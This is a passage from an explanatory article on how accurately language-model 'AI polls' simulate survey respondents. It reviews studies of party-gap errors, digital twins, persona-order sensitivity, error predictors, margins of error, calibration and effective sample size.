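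These findings conflict less than they appear to. Morris and colleagues found this flattening only between parties. The model did not understate agreement among Black voters, young people and college graduates, all groups that lean heavily Democratic. The errors by race and age were mostly in the high single digits, and those by education ranged from 7.6 to 9.6 points.

The clearer conflict is with Shor and colleagues, who also compared parties. They used all 30 answers to place every real and simulated person on a single left-right scale. Of the 27 models, 26 exaggerated the distance between Democrats and Republicans, and GPT-5 mini nearly doubled it. Some of the exaggeration may come from simulated people answering too consistently, since this kind of scale tends to place people further from the center if they give their party's answer to every question.

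The way researchers ask for answers may explain part of the disagreement. In 2025, Morris told GPT-4o-mini to return only the most likely response for each persona, and Shor and colleagues also collected a single answer per person. In the earlier example, 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a law. If a model estimates those rates correctly but is given only each person's party, its most likely answer is "support" for every Democrat and "oppose" for every Republican. The AI poll will then report 100% and 0% support, even though the model's estimates were perfect. If the researcher asks for probabilities and averages them, the result will be 70% and 30%.

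Choosing the most likely answer would produce nearly unanimous answers like those Pew found, though other faults could too. In June 2026, Morris and colleagues asked for probabilities instead, which should prevent this kind of exaggeration. But that doesn't explain party differences that are too small, because accurate probabilities would have reproduced the real gap.

A more likely cause is that Morris and colleagues filled in each persona's party, ideology and past vote with separate statistical models. In a demographic group where 65% of people voted for Trump, including 90% of the Republicans, a program that assigns party and vote separately would make only about 65% of the Republican personas Trump voters. A language model would be right to make these personas less conservative than real Republicans. This would also explain why the flattening appeared between parties but not between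 races, a pattern Morris and colleagues call paradoxical.

Both explanations are inferences from the published methods. The tests also used different models and questions, either of which could have affected the results. A cleaner experiment would give one model the same personas twice, each including the real person's party, and ask for single answers the first time and probabilities the second. Until someone runs it, a campaign that sees a 40-point gap between the parties in an AI poll can't assume the real gap is either smaller or larger.

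### Simulated people who are too alike

Researchers noticed early on that synthetic respondents vary too little. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (2024), which is now mainly of historical interest, Bisbee and colleagues gave ChatGPT personas based on real participants in the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies and asked it to rate how warmly each person felt toward various social and political groups. The average ratings were close to the real ones, but the answers varied less. According to Shor and colleagues, the study also found that ChatGPT got the links between people's characteristics and their opinions wrong, yet later researchers have mostly cited it as evidence that AI polls get toplines right.

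Preference tuning may also contribute to this by training a model to give the answer that raters like best rather than the full range of answers that people give. The notes in *AI-generated survey data* report that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, could assign more than 99% of the probability to one answer.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* tested whether more detailed personas would solve the problem, using twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions on topics including their personality, finances and reasoning. The researchers then invited the same people to 19 new studies and compared them with their twins on 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article. They defined accuracy as one minus the average gap between person and twin, measured as a fraction of the scale's length. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin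 answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The model's accuracy was 0.748, only slightly above the 0.734 it reached with no information about anyone. Using the full record was not significantly more accurate than using 14 demographic facts. The full record did improve the correlation, which measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins who also gave higher answers. But a correlation of 0.20 is still weak, so the twins predicted differences between individuals poorly.

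The twins' averages were also off by about 0.35 standard deviations, which would be about 18 percentage points on an evenly divided yes-or-no question. The researchers calculate that asking roughly ten real people would give a similarly accurate average. Experts they asked to predict how the twins would behave generally failed.

The paper groups the twins' faults into five distortions. The twins differ too little from one another (insufficient individuation), and they rely on what is typical of a person's demographic group (stereotyping). They represent some groups better than others (representation bias), and their answers have a political slant (ideological bias). They are more rational than the people they imitate (hyper-rationality). The studies and the main accuracy measures were registered in advance, but the researchers looked for these patterns after seeing the disappointing results,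 so the list is exploratory.

Hyper-rationality could affect an AI poll on any question that people answer from habit or a vague impression, though it would not necessarily favor either party. Stereotyping and insufficient individuation are more damaging to a campaign that wants to find people who disagree with their own side, such as Republicans who support a carbon tax, because those are the people an AI poll is most likely to leave out.

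### The order of a persona's details

Small changes to a prompt can affect the result. Morris tried to improve the 2025 AI poll by showing GPT-4o-mini 50 personas based on real people and those people's answers to the same question. This raised the average error from 4 to 6 points.

Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same information about 200 people, in the same words but in 100 different orders. A persona might begin with age in one version and ideology in another. The order should have made no difference, but on 13 of the 30 policy questions, the highest and lowest estimates of public support were at least 10 points apart. Estimated support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life ranged from 21% to 41%. The smallest range was 6 points, for increasing border patrols.

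These ranges compare the two most extreme results out of 100, so the effect of a typical reordering is smaller. The standard deviation across orders was 1.3 to 4.0 points, depending on the question. Some of that variation may be ordinary randomness in the model's answers, which repeating one order 100 times would measure. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also an old model, and newer ones may be less sensitive to order.

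Earlier questions can influence later answers in human surveys too, but nobody's opinion on abortion depends on whether a pollster recorded their age before their income. A margin of error based on the number of synthetic respondents would leave out variation caused by the order of these details, because it covers only sampling error. A pollster could also try several orders with the same personas and the same question, then publish whichever result the client liked best.

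## Can the size of an error be predicted before the question is asked?

AI polls would be more useful if the size of their errors could be predicted. Suppose an AI poll is usually two points off on abortion and fifteen points off on health care. A campaign that knew this could trust the abortion figure and pay for real interviews on health care, but otherwise it couldn't safely trust either figure. Gong and colleagues fitted a statistical model, an error predictor, to past errors and tested whether it could estimate the size of new ones from little more than the question's wording and a description of the group.

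They took 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, on subjects ranging from gun control to the war in Ukraine. They left out questions about facts, such as who was running for an office, and questions about the respondent's own experience or political leaning. They sorted respondents into 20 groups by ideology (five levels), gender (two categories) and race (white or non-white). For each of the 1,680 question-group pairs, they compared the human answers with GPT-4o-mini's single-individual and direct-distribution answers.

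### Three measures of a miss

The earlier example of two invented AI polls shows how Gong and colleagues' three measures differ. In it, 25 people chose each answer from 1 to 4 on a five-point scale. Poll A put 50 people at 2 and 50 at 3, while poll B moved each person's answer up one step.

| | AI poll A | AI poll B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0 | 0.25 |
| Standard-deviation difference | −0.6 | 0 |
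| Earth-mover's distance | 0.125 | 0.25 |

The mean difference is the gap between the average human answer and the average AI answer, as a fraction of the scale's length. Poll B is one step too high on a scale four steps long, so its mean difference is 0.25. The measure doesn't record direction, so on a yes-or-no question, an error of ten percentage points either way is a mean difference of 0.10.

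The standard-deviation difference is the AI poll's standard deviation minus the human poll's. A negative value, like poll A's, means the simulated people agree with one another more than the real people do.

The earth-mover's distance treats each set of answers as piles of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one set into the other. To correct poll A, 25 people have to move from 2 to 1 and another 25 from 3 to 4. Half the people move one step, so the average move is half a step, or 0.125 of the scale's length. This measure detects errors in both the average and the spread, so Gong and colleagues use it to assess overall fit.

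The paper reports an average earth-mover's distance of 0.090 for direct-distribution queries and an average mean difference of 0.147. These must be on different scales, because shifting an average takes at least as much movement as the size of the shift, so on a common scale the earth-mover's distance can never be smaller than the mean difference. The paper gives no formula for the adjustment. The standard deviations also seem to be on a different scale, because their largest difference is 0.591 and no standard deviation can exceed 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparisons within one measure are unaffected, but it would be a mistake to read 0.090 as a smaller error than 0.147.

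### Guessing the distribution worked better

The direct-distribution query fit better overall for 1,299 of the 1,680 pairs (77.3%). It also had the smaller mean difference for 72.7% of pairs, and its mean was closer to the human mean by about a tenth of the scale on average.

The largest gap was in spread, because the role-play answers were so often identical. Their standard deviation was on average 0.423 lower than the human figure, while the one from direct-distribution queries was only 0.042 too high. Role-play was more accurate in some cases where a group was close to unanimous, because direct-distribution queries then predicted disagreement that didn't exist.

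### How the error predictor works

The predictor takes numbers as input, so Gong and colleagues first used an OpenAI model to turn the text of each question, such as a gun-control question put to conservative white women, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Questions with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers then shortened each list to 100 numbers.

The researchers described the group with six columns of zeros and ones, for very liberal, liberal, conservative, very conservative, non-white and woman. Conservative white women had a 1 under "conservative" and "woman" and a 0 elsewhere. White moderate men had zeros throughout and were the comparison group. Four more columns recorded how many answers the question offered and which of four prompt wordings was used.

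With only these columns, conservatism would add the same amount to the predicted error on guns as on abortion. To let a group's effect vary by subject, the researchers multiplied each of the six group columns by each of the 100 embedding numbers, which produced 600 columns called interaction terms.

The predicted error is a weighted sum of all these columns. Ordinary regression chooses the weights that make the squared mistakes as small as possible. With about 700 columns and only 84 questions, it would find plenty of coincidences that fit the old questions and fail on new ones. Ridge regression discourages this by adding a penalty for large weights, so it minimizes

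Σ(actual error − predicted error)² + λ × Σ(weight²).

A larger λ pulls the weights closer to zero. Gong and colleagues used a Bayesian version, which estimates λ from the data instead of leaving the choice to the researcher.

Finally, they fitted the predictor to some of the questions and compared its predictions with the actual errors on the rest. They held out whole questions because a predictor that had already seen the error for conservative white women could easily guess the error for conservative white men on the same question. They scored the predictions with R², which is one minus the ratio of the predictor's squared mistakes to the squared mistakes from guessing the average error every time. A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0.

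### How much the prediction narrows the error

For direct-distribution queries, the predictor's test R² was 0.526 for overall fit, 0.687 for spread and 0.268 for average sentiment. A more flexible method based on decision trees did about equally well, so the choice of regression doesn't seem to have limited the predictor's accuracy. The interaction terms mattered more, since R² fell to 0.312, 0.378 and 0.175 without them.

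R² can make a predictor look more useful than it is, because it is based on squared errors. The typical size of the unexplained part is the standard deviation of the errors multiplied by √(1 − R²). The table applies this formula to the standard deviations in the paper. The results are approximate because the standard deviations cover all 84 questions, while R² covers only the held-out ones.

| What the predictor estimates | Standard deviation of the errors | Test R² | Typical residual | Reduction |
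|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.124 | 0.687 | 0.069 | 44% |
| Overall fit | 0.068 | 0.526 | 0.047 | 31% |
| Average sentiment | 0.140 | 0.268 | 0.120 | 14% |

Gong and colleagues describe the predictor's capabilities as strong. That is reasonable for spread, but the predictor is weak for the percentage of people who support something, which is what most clients want to know. Someone who assumed an average miss for every question would typically be wrong about the size of the miss by 0.140, compared with 0.120 using the predictor. Halving the 0.140 would take an R² of 0.75.

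The prediction also doesn't indicate whether the AI poll is too high or too low. If the poll puts support for a law at 55% and the predicted error is ten points, true support could be 45% or 65%, short of a majority or well above one. The predicted error is itself uncertain by about 12 points, so an actual error anywhere from zero to 22 points would be unsurprising, and true support could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 77%.

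In principle, the predicted spread could show which way the poll had missed, because spread changes with the share of people who give each answer. On a yes-or-no question, the standard deviation is 0.497 if 45% of people say yes and 0.477 if 65% do. That difference of 0.020 is much smaller than the predictor's typical residual for spread, which is 0.069.

Researchers could fit the same kind of regression to errors that keep their plus or minus sign. If that worked, a pollster could correct the poll by subtracting the predicted error, which would be much more useful than a warning.

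The predictor failed for single-individual queries. Every test R² was negative, from −0.09 to −0.45, so guessing the average error would have been more accurate. One likely reason is that role-play answers are so often unanimous. If the model slightly favors "support", an AI poll may report 100% support, and a small change in the question can turn that into 0%. If 60% of real people support the proposal, the error then jumps from 40 points to 60. A predictor that adds up gradual effects will fit such jumps poorly.

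Gong and colleagues also tried to predict how much better one type of query would do than the other on a given question, but those test scores were negative too. Direct-distribution queries are the better choice overall, but the predictor couldn't identify the questions where the other type did better.

The version of the predictor without interaction terms gives some idea of where the errors are largest. The mean difference was 0.065 higher for very conservative groups than for moderates and 0.046 higher for conservative groups, but only 0.013 higher for very liberal groups and 0.008 higher for liberal ones. Race and gender made almost no difference to average sentiment. The researchers suggest that questions about abortion and about race and gender attitudes were easier than most. They infer this from correlations between topic labels and single numbers in the embeddings, so this finding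 is weaker than the one about ideology.

### What the predictor depends on

The predictor is a second model that uses nothing from inside GPT-4o-mini. It learns from old comparisons between AI and human answers, so a pollster who wants these warnings needs an archive of real surveys and has to run the AI poll on all of them first.

The pollster may also have to fit a new predictor whenever the language model changes. Shor and colleagues found much larger errors for both parties in the newer of two Gemini Flash models, so a predictor fitted to the older model would have underestimated the newer one's errors for both parties.

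Gong and colleagues' data have 6,720 rows, with four prompt wordings for each of the 1,680 pairs, but they cover only 84 questions. In a test of how the predictor handles new questions, each question counts as one independent trial. Because the 84 questions had to be divided between fitting and testing, the test had a few dozen trials at most. A different division could have produced noticeably different scores.

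The paper's training scores support the same conclusion. A predictor normally does better on the data used to fit it, but for overall fit, R² was lower in training (0.474) than in the test (0.526). For average sentiment, it fell from 0.473 in training to 0.268 in the test. Most of the training scores for single-individual queries are negative, which ridge regression shouldn't produce on its own training data. The paper labels these scores as in-sample, but they may come from repeated splits within the training set. If so, 0.473 and 0.268 both estimate how well the predictor does on unseen data, and the gap between them shows how much the score depends on which questions are in the test.

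GPT-4o-mini's training data may also have included some of the survey results, which came out in March 2023, seven months before the training data end. Gong and colleagues think it unlikely that the data included results for these particular groups, but they can't rule it out. If some were included, the model's errors on these questions would be unusually small, and a predictor fitted to them would underestimate the errors on new questions.

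Question text and group labels also can't be used to predict errors that come from how a persona is written. Shor and colleagues got different results by reordering the same facts, but Gong and colleagues' predictor would give the same prediction for every order. Gong and colleagues did test whether asking for a justification, or reminding the model that opinion needn't follow a bell curve, affected the errors. They found only small effects, but they always described the group in the same way.

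Gong and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They tested one language model against one survey, and they call their 20 groups a coarse reduction of human individuality. They recommend trying other models, more detailed groups and a wider range of questions.

### A harder test on the 2024 survey

Gong and colleagues planned to apply their method to the 2024 Cooperative Election Study. The closest thing to that test is Ye and Yoganarasimhan's *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026), which used 133 questions from the survey, with about 5,000 respondents for each. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer as those respondents, then tried to predict from each question's wording how hard the model's answers would be to correct with human data.

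They call the quantity they predict rectification difficulty. It is the variance left in people's answers after a researcher has made the best use of the AI answers to explain it:

A = Var(human answer − λ × AI answer),

where λ (a different quantity from the penalty in ridge regression) is whichever number between 0 and 1 makes A smallest. When the AI answers are useless, λ is 0 and A is just the variance of the human answers. The purpose is to decide which questions need the most human respondents.

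This differs from the error in the topline. If every AI answer were one point too high, the poll would be badly wrong, but A would be zero because subtracting one point would fix it. If the AI gave every respondent the public's true average answer, the topline would be perfect, but the answers wouldn't show how people differ, and A would be at its maximum.

The 133 questions belong to 40 families, such as a series of items about Gaza. Ye and Yoganarasimhan kept each family together, so the predictor was never tested on a question from a family it had been trained on. They warn that splitting closely related questions between the training and test sets overstates accuracy. Gong and colleagues held out individual questions, so if their 84 included similar families, some test questions may have had near-copies in the training set.

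Under the stricter test, R² averaged 0.165 and ranged from about 0.11 to 0.22 across 50 repeated divisions of the questions. The same method reached 0.556 on 68 behavioral-economics questions that GPT-4o had answered as digital twins. Ye and Yoganarasimhan attribute the difference to the political survey's wider range of subjects and answer formats. That variety would also make the survey more like a real pollster's work.

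Some of what the predictor learned from the political survey also applied to the behavioral-economics questions. It ranked them by difficulty with a correlation of 0.52, even though a different language model had produced the answers, compared with 0.73 when it was trained on other behavioral-economics questions.

But it is less clear that these predictors were learning about AI. On the behavioral-economics questions, the AI answers reduced the variance by only 4.1% on average. On 40 of the 133 political questions, including the 2024 presidential vote, λ was zero and the AI answers didn't help. Rectification difficulty was therefore close to the ordinary variance of people's answers, so much of what the predictors learned must have been which questions divide people.

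### When digital personas match real people

In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) also found that the best guide to accuracy was how divided people were. They used the LISS panel, a random sample of Dutch households whose members answer surveys year after year. They built personas from what people had reported before 2023 and had three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) predict the same people's later answers. One test used questions the panel asks repeatedly, on subjects such as health and politics, and another used one-off topical questions. Each covered 500 people.

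The personas ranged from 34 background facts to a summary of the person's past answers plus the earlier answers most relevant to the new question. The extra detail made the overall distribution of answers more realistic but improved individual accuracy less. On the repeated questions, GPT-5.4 matched 48% of answers when it had no information about the person and 53% when it had the fullest persona. On the topical questions, the fullest persona raised the match rate only from 44.5% to 45.2%. The three models also differed little in accuracy.

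Jia and colleagues then fitted their own error predictors, which estimated whether GPT-5.4 would match a given person's answer to a given question. They varied the information the predictors could use. The table shows how often the best one was right.

| Information available to the predictor | Repeated questions | Topical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including how varied people's answers were | 75.7% | 76.1% |
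| Subject, question format and the person's background | 70.5% | 69.3% |
| Question format and the person's background only | 68.5% | 65.2% |

The predictors did better than making the same guess every time. Always guessing a match would be right about 53% of the time on the repeated questions, and always guessing a miss would be right about 55% of the time on the topical ones.

The most useful information for the predictor was how varied the human answers were, which nobody knows until the survey is over. Accuracy was highest on questions where most people agreed and for people who usually gave common answers. Without knowing how varied the answers were or how unusual each person's answers were, the predictor's advantage over simple betting fell by about a quarter for the repeated questions and about a third for the topical ones.

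The remaining findings can still help someone planning a survey. The personas were more accurate on questions with two possible answers than on questions with many. They were also more accurate on family life, politics and religion than on leisure and personality, which depend more on a person's own experience. Accuracy was similar across gender, age and household type. Jia and colleagues didn't compare people by party, where the American studies found some of the largest differences.

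This pattern arises partly because a model can match most people on a lopsided question by repeating the majority's answer. Jia and colleagues also scored individual answers, and the topline may be easy to predict even when individual answers are hard to predict. Americans are deeply divided over President Trump, for example, yet his approval rating was among Morris and colleagues' most accurate results. A pollster has to decide whether errors in individual answers or in toplines matter before choosing a predictor.

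Jia and colleagues caution that their results come from one country and cover only questions with a fixed set of answers. They also favored panel members who had answered the most questions, and pollsters will rarely have this much information about the people they want to simulate.

### Predictions made before the survey

All of these teams tested their predictors on surveys that were already finished. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) instead reports forecasts for an upcoming annual survey of Baltimore and its suburbs. On July 8, 2026, before interviewing began, the team registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 questions that were new that year. To produce them, the model answered as each of 1,271 people from the 2025 survey, using that person's answers to 258 earlier questions. The 2026 survey then reached 1,161 residents.

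The simulated averages ranked the questions in roughly the same order as the real averages (a rank correlation of 0.71). Two simple statistical methods using the 2025 answers reached only about 0.2. Half of the simulated averages were within 0.06 of the real ones on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a good result for questions nobody had asked in that form before.

However, eight of the 22 were off by more than 0.10, some by a wide margin. The simulation estimated that 64% of residents had opened their windows in the past 24 hours, when only 37.5% had. It estimated that people walked a few times a week, when the real average was closer to a few times a month. It also greatly overestimated how difficult residents expected it to be to find a home equivalent to their own.

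Bafna and colleagues didn't try to predict these errors, but their results show which errors a useful predictor would have to identify. Jia and colleagues' finding about personal experience would have given some reason to doubt the AI's answers to the questions on windows and walking. The number of possible answers would have been a poor guide to the error on the windows question, which had only two, yes and no.

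The simulation would not have helped much in finding the divisive questions either. Its ranking of the 22 questions by how much people's answers varied correlated at only 0.31 with the real ranking, too weak to pass the test the researchers had set in advance. When they split the real respondents into two random halves, the halves' rankings correlated at 0.92. So some questions clearly divided people more than others, and GPT-4.1 mostly failed to identify them.

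The same design would work for testing an error predictor. A team could publish the error it expects on each question, run the survey, and check whether the largest errors occurred where it had predicted.

### Is a weak warning better than none?

Gong and colleagues argue that the errors of direct-distribution queries are at least partly predictable, while they describe the uncertainty of single-individual queries as "essentially unbounded". They think this predictability could be a decisive advantage for many uses.

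An R² of 0.268 implies a correlation of about 0.52 between predicted and actual misses. If both follow a bell curve and a pollster flags the fifth of questions with the largest predicted misses, roughly 44% of the flagged questions would be among the actual worst fifth, compared with 20% if the pollster chose at random. That improvement is worthwhile for deciding where to spend an interviewing budget. But more than half of the worst questions would still go unflagged, which is a serious problem for anyone who plans to publish the unflagged results without checking them.

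Even without a predictor, a pollster who has compared AI polls with surveys in the past can use the size of those errors to set a limit for the next one, so "unbounded" is also too strong. Lin, Wang and Iyengar (2025) turn this idea into a formal method in *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves*. Because human surveys have sampling error too, they replace the measured gap on each past question with the largest gap between the AI poll and public opinion that is consistent with the human sample. They then find the level that, say, 90% of these gaps stay below, with an adjustment for the uncertainty in each survey.

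This method works for any language model and either type of query, and it requires no theory about why some questions are hard. But it gives the same limit for every question, so a campaign can't use it to decide which results to distrust. If the worst tenth of past errors were above 25 points, the limit would be 25 points even for presidential approval.

The mathematical guarantee also requires a great many past questions, because it includes a correction that shrinks as the archive grows. With 84 questions, and confidence levels of 95% throughout, Lin and colleagues' formula gives a correction of about 0.65, so a limit meant to cover 90% of new questions is guaranteed to cover only about 25%. Reducing the correction to 0.05 would take about 20,000 questions. These are worst-case figures, and the limit would probably hold much more often in practice.

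The method's main assumption is that new questions come from the same population as the old ones, and a larger archive can't remove it. Gong and colleagues' predictor also relies on new questions resembling old ones. Both are therefore least dependable on questions about new events, where there are also no earlier polls to consult.

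## Does a model's own confidence, or a larger simulated sample, reveal its errors?

Error predictors and limits based on past errors both require surveys of real people. A pollster without such surveys can still look for warning signs in the AI poll by calculating a margin of error, running the poll again, trying another model or asking the model how confident it is. These checks are cheap, but none compares the poll's results with real public opinion.

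### A margin of error for simulated people

On an evenly divided question, the standard formula gives a margin of error of 4.4 points for 500 respondents and 1.4 for 5,000. Those figures are reasonable for a random sample of people, though slightly low. A survey of 5,119 people for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) had a margin of 1.6 points after weighting.

Morris and colleagues increased the number of simulated people in their June 2026 system from 500 to 5,000 to test whether a larger sample helped. The table compares the result with a random sample, in percentage points. A 95% margin of error is larger than the typical error, so the third column converts it into an average error for a fairer comparison.

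| Sample size | Margin, random sample | Average error, random sample | Average error, AI poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| 5,000 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 6.7 |

Increasing the sample size tenfold cuts a random sample's error by about two-thirds, but it reduced the AI poll's error by only a tenth of a point. Errors within subgroups didn't improve either, staying at about 11 points by party, 7.5 by race, and 7.2 by age and education.

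Adding simulated people reduces the random error that comes from which personas the pollster drew and which answer the model gave for each. As the sample grows, the result approaches the average the model would produce over unlimited queries, and the margin of error indicates how close the poll is likely to be to that average. A random sample of real people approaches the public's average instead, provided that the people who answer resemble those who don't, so its margin of error indicates how close the poll is likely to be to public opinion.

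Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, illustrate the problem with a question on which the true figure is 40% and the model's is 60%. With half a dozen synthetic answers, the margin of error includes the true figure but is too wide to be useful. From about 18 answers onward, it excludes the true figure, and each additional answer makes the wrong result look more precise.

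Overly one-sided answers are one of the most common faults of AI polls, and the formula also gives them smaller margins. The margin depends on p(1 − p), which shrinks as p moves away from 50%. With 1,000 respondents, the margin is 3.1 points for a result of 50%, 1.1 points for 97%, and zero if everyone agrees. The nearly unanimous answers that Smith and the rest of the Pew team found would therefore have unusually small margins, however wrong they were.

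### Agreement between repeated runs

If an AI poll puts support at 60% today and 61% tomorrow, the model is consistent, but actual public support could still be 45%.

When each query simulates a single individual, agreement between runs can't serve as a separate warning sign, because it is also the poll's result. If 19 of 20 answers for conservative white women are "support", the poll reports 95% support, whether the group is united or the model's answers vary too little.

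Consistency is somewhat more informative on questions with a right answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) collected 265,000 answers to graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics problems, with 50 attempts at each assigned problem. The more often a model's attempts agreed, the more likely the majority answer was to be correct, but the rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59, depending on the comparison. Agreement was least useful for the most consistent frontier model. On the science questions, its attempts agreed strongly in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those.

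These results don't transfer directly to polls. A perfect model would give the one correct answer to a science question every time, but a perfect simulation of a divided public would give varied answers. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models answered questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. Their answers varied little, but the direction or size of the bias changed from topic to topic, which a pollster could not have detected from the consistency alone.

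Studies of synthetic respondents also usually report on only one version of a model, according to *Probable but Not Valid*, so the consistency they find may not hold after the model is updated.

A more useful test is to change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the result changes. Reordering the details in a persona moved Shor and colleagues' estimate of support for one abortion restriction by up to 20 points, so whatever the truth is, at least one of the estimates must have been off by 10 points or more. But if the estimate had stayed the same in every order, it could still have been wrong by any amount.

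### Agreement between models

Comparing different models can show that some are badly wrong, but not which ones. In Morris's 2025 test, the average error ranged from 4 to 23 points across several OpenAI models. Picking the newest would have been a mistake, since o3 and GPT-5 both did worse than the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini.

In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), language models answered a survey meant for computer security experts. The models agreed little with one another, and about as little with six human experts. The disagreement between models would have been a useful warning that they might not match the experts. But the experts also disagreed widely among themselves, so low agreement alone doesn't show that the models are wrong.

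Agreement between models is harder to interpret, because they can make the same mistake. All nine models that Parikh and colleagues studied overstated Kamala Harris's favorability, possibly because they learn from similar text. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of simulated attitudes to retirement, repeats an earlier argument that this text doesn't show what people in general think, because it comes from the unusual group of people who write in public, and they choose which of their thoughts to publish. Even quite different models could therefore miss the opinions of people who never post anything.

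The more similar two models' errors are, the less a pollster gains from averaging them. If the errors are equally large and have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average is √((1 + ρ)/2) times that of one model. That is 29% smaller if the errors are unrelated (ρ = 0) and no smaller if they are identical (ρ = 1). Morris and colleagues found no improvement from combining GPT and Claude, and took this as a sign that the models shared their remaining biases.

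That conclusion may be too strong. Both models answered as the same personas, and the researchers attributed 3.6 of the poll's 6.6 points of error to mistakes in the personas' traits. Even two models with nothing in common would share some errors if they both treated a Trump voter as a Harris voter. To separate the two explanations, researchers could repeat the comparison with personas based on real people's reported party and vote.

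*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* notes earlier findings that combining simulated respondents helps on some tasks and not on others. Larger models may match human patterns better overall while exaggerating particular distortions, such as being better with numbers than people are.

### Asking the model how sure it is

A pollster can ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100%, or read the probability it assigns to its answer. The confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right.

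Researchers often summarize the mismatch as the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, and gives another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the expected calibration error is 10 points.

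Research reviewed in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) commonly finds that a language model's raw confidence often doesn't match how often it is right and needs correction. High accuracy on a task doesn't guarantee trustworthy confidence, and overconfidence can persist after companies train a model to follow instructions. This evidence is about language models in general, so it gives reason to distrust a model's stated confidence when it is used for polling, but it doesn't show how large the problem is there.

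It is also less clear what calibration means for a poll. The June 2026 system might give one persona a 65% chance of approving of the president, a 30% chance of disapproving and a 5% chance of not knowing. The system averages these numbers across personas to produce the topline, although they look like statements of confidence. They can be calibrated overall and still produce bad toplines. For example, a model might give every persona a 70% chance of supporting each of two proposals when real support is 90% for one and 50% for the other. The probabilities are perfectly calibrated because support averages 70% across both proposals, but each topline is off by 20 points.

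A pollster needs to know how far the topline itself could be from the truth. The model could give a range, such as 90% confidence that support is between 50% and 60%. But a pollster can't rely on the 90% without checking how often the model's earlier ranges contained the real figure, which requires surveys of people.

Some models express doubt by declining to answer. Parikh and colleagues excluded some models from their comparison because those models gave no usable percentage or refused to answer, citing uncertainty about the election. The remaining models may have been the ones most likely to give confident numbers, and therefore the most overconfident. A polling company would run the same risk if it replaced every model that refused with one that answered.

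### Missing "don't know" answers

People can also tell a pollster that they don't know. In Morris's first test, 3% of real respondents, equivalent to about 8 million American adults, said this about Trump's performance. The share of synthetic respondents who said so rounded to zero. On zoning, discussed earlier, 29% of real people and none of the simulated ones said they didn't know.

The missing answers explain only part of the zoning error. Among real respondents who had an opinion, 39% wanted to limit local zoning rules, compared with 59% of the synthetic respondents. So even if the pollster had excluded undecided respondents, the AI poll would have been off by 20 points and shown the wrong side ahead.

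Morris's instruction to return only the most likely answer probably contributed to the problem. Under that instruction, a model could give every persona a realistic 29% chance of not knowing and still never answer "don't know". The instruction can also exaggerate party differences.

In the June 2026 system, the number of undecided people can't be used as a sign of the model's own uncertainty, because the prompt largely determined that number. For obscure policies, the prompt included an instruction that "don't know" should often be the most likely answer for people who pay little attention to politics.

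Even a correct share of "don't know" answers wouldn't reveal the poll's errors. "Don't know" describes the simulated person's uncertainty about zoning, not the model's uncertainty about the public. A model could correctly estimate that 29% of people are undecided and still badly misjudge the views of the other 71%.

A pollster would find a complete absence of undecided people suspicious even without running a survey. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) proposes three tests to run before any large comparison with human answers. One checks whether the differences between simulated groups fit what people who know the subject would expect, but a model that exaggerates familiar stereotypes might pass it easily. Only a simulation that passes all three tests is worth validating further, and it still needs to be compared with real people.

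### How many people is a simulation worth?

Huang and colleagues propose replacing the number of synthetic respondents with an effective sample size, which estimates how many real people's answers would be as informative as the simulation. They compare a language model to a call center staffed by a few people picked at random from the public, where each query reaches one of them. If only 50 people work there, a pollster who calls 5,000 times will learn only what those 50 think.

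To estimate the number, the researchers need past questions that real people have answered. They generate many synthetic answers to each question and calculate a confidence interval, the range within the margin of error, from the first few. Then they add more answers and check at each step whether the interval still contains the human average. Small samples give wide intervals that usually contain it. As the sample grows, the intervals narrow around the model's own average and start to miss the human one.

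The method picks the largest sample size at which the intervals miss on no more than 2.5% of past questions, as long as every smaller size also meets this limit. A 95% coverage target would normally allow misses on 5%, but the limit is stricter because sampling error in the human averages can hide up to about half of the misses. The method also multiplies each margin by √C, where C is 2 in the experiments, because an ordinary interval around a biased average can't reach 95% coverage at any sample size. The effective sample size is the chosen sample size divided by C.

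They tested eight models on 385 opinion questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, with almost 1.5 million human answers. GPT-4o did best and was worth about 58 people. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo came next, ahead of the much newer GPT-5 mini. When the same models simulated school students answering mathematics questions, each was worth about 20 students or fewer. All eight are older than the models in Verasight's 2026 tests, so these figures may not apply to current models.

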